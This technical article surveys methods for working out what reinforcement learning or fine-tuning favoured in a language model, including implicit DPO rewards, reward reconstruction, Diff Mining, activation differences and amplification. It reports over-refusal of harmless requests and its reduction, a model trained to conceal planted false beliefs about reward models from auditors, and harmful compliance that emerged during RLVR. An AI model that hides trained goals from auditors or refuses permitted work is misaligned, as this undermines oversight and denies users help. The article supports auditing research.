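Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this formula in *Direct Preference Optimization* to train models on human preferences without a separate reward model. Calculating Z would mean adding up a term for every possible text. But Z is the same for all completions of one prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one completion's reward from another's. Suppose two completions of a prompt have log ratios of 6 and 1 nats, and β = 0.1. The first completion's reward is then 0.1 × (6 − 1) = 0.5 higher than the second's.

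The tester can recover only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. A difference of 0.5 could come from rewards of 0.5 and 0, or of 100.5 and 100. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal model unchanged, so no measurement of the trained model could reveal that amount.

For the same reason, log ratios from different prompts aren't comparable. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, a correct answer had a log ratio of 0.69 nats on an easy problem and 8.8 nats on a hard one, although both earned a reward of 1.

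In the formula, q is the penalty's reference model. Rafailov and colleagues normally use the model after supervised fine-tuning, not the base model. A tester who used the base model instead would count the effects of supervised fine-tuning as reward. If that fine-tuning had made a sign-off phrase 5 nats more probable, the phrase would seem to have received an extra 0.5 of reward.

### When the formula misleads

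The formula gives a reward for any pair of models, even if nobody used a reward to train either one. With β = 0.1, the log ratio of 12 nats for "Cheerio for now" in the earlier example converts to 1.2 units of reward, though the model learned the phrase by imitation and nobody scored it. Using the formula means assuming that a reward caused the difference, so the result can't be evidence that one did.

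Even when a developer used a reward and a KL penalty, training may have stopped before the optimum. With a reward of 0 or 1, all correct answers to one problem should have the same log ratio at the optimum. If two correct answers have log ratios of 40 and 10 nats and β = 0.1, the formula implies that their rewards differ by 3, which is impossible because both earned 1.

If the developer hasn't published β, the tester can't convert nats into reward. A difference of 5 nats means 0.5 units of reward when β is 0.1 and 0.05 units when β is 0.01. The order of the completions and the relative sizes of the gaps between them are still informative.

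DAPO drops the KL penalty, so it has no β. How far a text's probability rises depends on its reward, how often training sampled it, and when the developer stopped the run. A large log ratio could mean that the text received slightly more reward than the alternatives over many updates, or that it received the same reward but happened to be sampled early.

Evidence also suggests that a model's own probabilities make a poor reward model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared rewards calculated from log-probabilities with rewards from an added output layer that reads the model's internal state. The two kinds can share the same language model, training data and loss function. The rewards calculated from probabilities tended to generalise worse, especially to unfamiliar data, and relied more on superficial features of the tokens.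 A high log ratio for an unfamiliar text may therefore reflect its wording more than what the reward was meant to measure.

### Reconstructing a reward from samples

Researchers can estimate a reward without token probabilities. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, took one response to each prompt from a model trained with RLHF and, by default, four from the same model before RLHF. They trained a separate network to identify which response came from the RLHF model. The ideal score for this task is the log ratio plus a constant for each prompt, so it has the same form as the reward in the formula.

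Researchers tested the method with five known reward models, starting each time from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. The reconstructed rewards ranked responses much as the true ones did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. They then trained the same starting model on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's responses to the original RLHF model's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

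But retraining did not reproduce everything that RLHF had changed. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison of their method with alternatives, the retrained model's average true reward rose from 2.15 to 4.41, close to the original RLHF model's 4.55. Its KL divergence from the original RLHF model was still 0.024, about half the starting model's 0.046. The two models earned similar rewards despite this difference, which suggests that many of the original's changes had little effect on its reward.

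Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many reward functions can lead to the same model, and don't claim to recover the exact one. Their network learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of responses. If a verbal habit spread by accident during RLHF, the network would probably give it a high reward too.

### Diff Mining

These methods score complete responses, so the tester needs responses that contain the feature. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, instead look for changes in how two models continue ordinary text. They work with *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before converting them to probabilities. With the settings they recommend, the steps are:

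1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 random web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts.
2. In each context, subtract the starting model's logit from the trained model's logit for every token in the vocabulary.
3. List the 100 tokens whose logits rose most in that context.
4. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and keep the 100 most frequent.

Within one context, a token's logit difference equals its log ratio plus a constant, so both give the same ranking.

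One test model had learned false facts about baking from synthetic documents. The logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by an average of 2.94. A rise of that size makes "cake" about 19 times as probable relative to a token whose logit didn't change. In a sentence about a parliamentary vote, the probability of "cake" might rise from one in a billion to one in 50 million. Nobody would see that change by sampling text, but it is easy to find by counting small rises across thousands of contexts.

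A single list can mix the effects of several kinds of training data. To separate these effects, Kocher and colleagues build a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. They fill in the largest logit increases and set every other entry to zero. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* then approximates this table as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One defines a few topics, each a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and the other gives the strength of each topic in each context. The tester chooses the number of topics.

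Kocher and colleagues tried this with five topics on a model that had learned false facts about baking and about comments in Python code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained code-related words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings of the synthetic documents. The capitals were not selected for, since the documents were meant to teach false facts.

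Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data also had a side effect: in many cases, it made pornographic tokens more likely. The team suggests that earlier training had suppressed these tokens and that the web text partly restored them. A token on the list can therefore reflect the format of the data or the undoing of earlier training, as well as what the developer wanted to teach.

The method's top tokens for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". The model really does differ from its base model in this way, but it acquired the difference by imitating R1, so the method can't show whether R1's own training favoured those words.

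### How many planted beliefs it found

Kocher and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had built for auditing exercises. Those researchers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models favour, such as recipes containing chocolate, and then to hide those beliefs. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "AI" was among the 100 most raised tokens in about 60% of contexts, "Kotlin" in 15% and "chocolate" in 12.5%.

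An auditor would learn less from the tokens than this share suggests, because Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs and could match tokens to it. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" might guess that the training involved this programming language, but not that the model believes reward models penalise one particular feature of it. The 52 highest-ranked tokens also include "for", "in", "XYZ" and several digits, which an auditor without the list would have to recognise as irrelevant.

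The choice of reference text also affects what the method finds. With multilingual text, it found many colour words, which fit a planted belief about responses in Spanish. With school mathematics problems, it found "odds", which fits a belief about how to write probabilities. If a feature appears only in unusual contexts, the tester may need to include such contexts in the reference text.

The two models must share a tokeniser, because otherwise their vocabularies don't match and their token scores can't be subtracted. This is rarely a problem for a model and its own base, but it often rules out a substitute base model from another family. Some companies' interfaces return scores for only the few most probable tokens, which makes the method much harder to use because most of the informative tokens rank far lower.

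### Activation differences and amplification

*Activation Difference Lens* (ADL) compares the models' activations, the numbers they calculate internally while processing text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. At a middle layer, they subtracted the starting model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences at each token position. They interpreted the average difference by inserting it into a prompt to see which tokens the model then predicted, and by adding it to the model's activations while it wrote, which made the text resemble the fine-tuning data.

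An agent based on GPT-5 used the ADL results to try to work out what 33 models had learned. With five chances to question the models, it identified the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent without ADL identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 chances.

ADL requires the weights of both models. Because it averages over contexts, it can miss a change that occurs in only a few of them or that pushes activations in different directions in different contexts.

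*Logit-difference amplification* exaggerates a change until it appears in sampled text. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, the next token comes from these logits:

amplified logit = trained logit + α × (trained logit − starting logit)

If training has reached the KL-penalised optimum for a choice between single tokens, setting α = 1 has the same effect as halving β. For longer texts, the effects are only approximately the same.

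Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage, the model gave a harmful response about once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to one in 30.

Goodfire warns that amplification exaggerates how common a behaviour is, so it can't be used to estimate frequency. The tester also has to choose prompts that bring the behaviour out and recognise it when it appears. If α is too high, the text becomes incoherent. Kocher and colleagues point out that some tokens whose probability has been raised are still so improbable that the text may become incoherent before amplification makes them appear. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it doesn't generate text.

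### Are the test models too easy?

Most tests of these methods use models fine-tuned on one narrow subject. If every training document is about cake, a model can predict the documents better by making cake-related text more likely in every context. Minder and colleagues argue that this bias leaves unrealistically strong traces, so success on such models may not carry over to models with ordinary, varied training.

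They tested this explanation by removing the trace. They computed the average difference between the fine-tuned and starting models' activations. Then, as the fine-tuned model processed text, they replaced the component of its activations along that direction with the starting model's. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect if the trace came from overfitting.

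Adding just 4,000 ordinary texts to the 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened the traces substantially. In one small Llama model, the traces fell to the level of the starting model, although the model also learned the false facts less well. With equal amounts of ordinary text and fine-tuning documents, no agent averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant identifying the general subject.

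Diff Mining works better than ADL when the training data is mixed. Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on versions of Qwen3 1.7B that had learned the false baking facts. The training data ranged from baking documents alone to a mix with twice as much ordinary text as baking documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining produced a larger share of relevant tokens, and an agent that saw those tokens described the fine-tuning more accurately. However, the comparison covers only one small model and one subject, and even the most diluted training data was still one-third baking documents.

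Language models did all the judging in this comparison. GPT-5-mini received a description of the fine-tuning and judged whether each token was relevant to it. A GPT-5 agent proposed an explanation, and GPT-5-mini graded it. Kocher and colleagues averaged over repeated runs to reduce noise, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that every run shares. The judge was instructed to reject generic tokens such as common word endings, so the scores mostly measure how well a method finds topics, and a real change in style could be counted as irrelevant.

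Few models in commercial use have had such narrow training. Minder and colleagues found weaker but partly detectable traces in models adapted to a specialist field, and minimal traces or none in models with broad chat training. Reinforcement learning on thousands of varied tasks also has no single subject, so the easiest changes to find should be habits that are useful across many tasks, such as hedging or checking a step. Finding nothing with these methods in a broadly trained model is only weak evidence that training didn't favour a particular feature, especially a rare one.

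A narrow final stage can also hide what came before it. Minder and colleagues had an agent compare base models with models that had gone through chat training and then learned false facts. The agent did about as well as when it compared models from just before and just after they learned the false facts. The last stage stood out even though chat training accounted for part of the difference between the base and final models.

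Success also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that compares two models' weights and was tested on 56 models with planted behaviours. The method worked much better than earlier methods on models trained on synthetic documents, but barely beat the baseline on models trained on transcripts.

Nearly all of these test models learned from example texts rather than from a reward. The tests therefore measure how well a method identifies what the examples contained, and a method that does this well may still fail to identify what a reward favoured.

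### Experiments on the training itself

To establish that a reward favoured a feature, it helps to change the training or the feature and see what happens. The four main experiments test different parts of the claim.

Repeating the training with another random seed helps to rule out chance but not by-products. A phrase whose frequency drifts at random is as likely to fall as to rise in each new run, so the chance that it rises in all of ten new runs is about 1 in 1,000.

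Comparing checkpoints can show when a behaviour began to change. Goodfire asked OLMo 2 1B to say something harmful about a birthday party. Before RLVR, the model refused in all 50,000 attempts. By the end, it complied about once in 100 attempts. After 5% of the run, it still refused every time under normal sampling, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts, so the change began early in RLVR. It was probably a by-product, since there is no obvious reason why rewarding verifiably correct answers would favour insults about a party.

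If a feature spreads under the original reward but not when the tester replaces part of that reward, the replaced part probably mattered. Beigi and colleagues did something similar with a model that refused 23.4% of harmless requests. They broke their reconstructed reward into separate features and identified those unusually active in examples of excessive caution. Refusals of harmless requests fell to 10.8% when they trained the model further without rewarding these features, and to 8.2% when they penalised the features. The model still refused about 90% of harmful requests.

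These results suggest that the reward for caution was sustaining the unnecessary refusals. Part of the fall may have another cause, because a KL penalty reduced refusals to 18.2% with the reward unchanged. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the problem, so it works only for features that the tester already suspects.

To test whether the reward favours a feature, the tester can rewrite responses without it and score both versions. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the tester has to remove the feature from the reasoning, let the model continue from there, and check how often it reaches the right answer.

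Small effects are difficult to measure this way. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time after an odd phrase and 57% of the time after a plain equivalent. Detecting this difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 4,200 continuations of each kind. Yet an effect this small can make the phrase much more common. If each round of training keeps only the correct responses and imitates them, the odds of the phrase relative to the plain wording grow by a factor of 60/57 per round, or 0.05 nats. After 100 rounds, the odds would be about 170 times as high (5 nats), provided the gap in accuracy persists. An experiment with a few hundred continuations could easily find no effect for a phrase that training had strongly favoured.

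Since a phrase's usefulness can change during training, it is best to repeat the removal test on earlier checkpoints where they exist.

### What an outsider can run

| Experiment | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Another seed | The starting model, data, reward and training recipe, and enough computing power |
| Checkpoints over time | Checkpoints from before, during and after reinforcement learning |
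| A different reward | The same as for another seed |
| Removing the feature | The reward, and a way to make the model continue from edited text |

Removing the feature usually takes the least effort for an open model trained on mathematics problems, because anyone can check the answers. If the reward came from a private reward model, an outsider has to use a substitute, and a feature that doesn't affect the substitute's score may have raised the original's. Outsiders can run all four experiments on small models whose developers have released everything, but the results may not apply to much larger models.

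An outsider studying a closed model can often only compare its outputs with those of another model, but this can still be informative. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that having a language model describe the differences worked about as well as a method based on internal features, and usually gave more abstract descriptions.

In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent wrote its own prompts to look for differences between two models. It rarely reported differences when both models were identical. The team then tried it on a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume the user is female. The agent correctly reported that this model gave shorter answers with less formatting and was less likely to mention being an AI. It never found the assumption about the user's gender, which was the purpose of the training.
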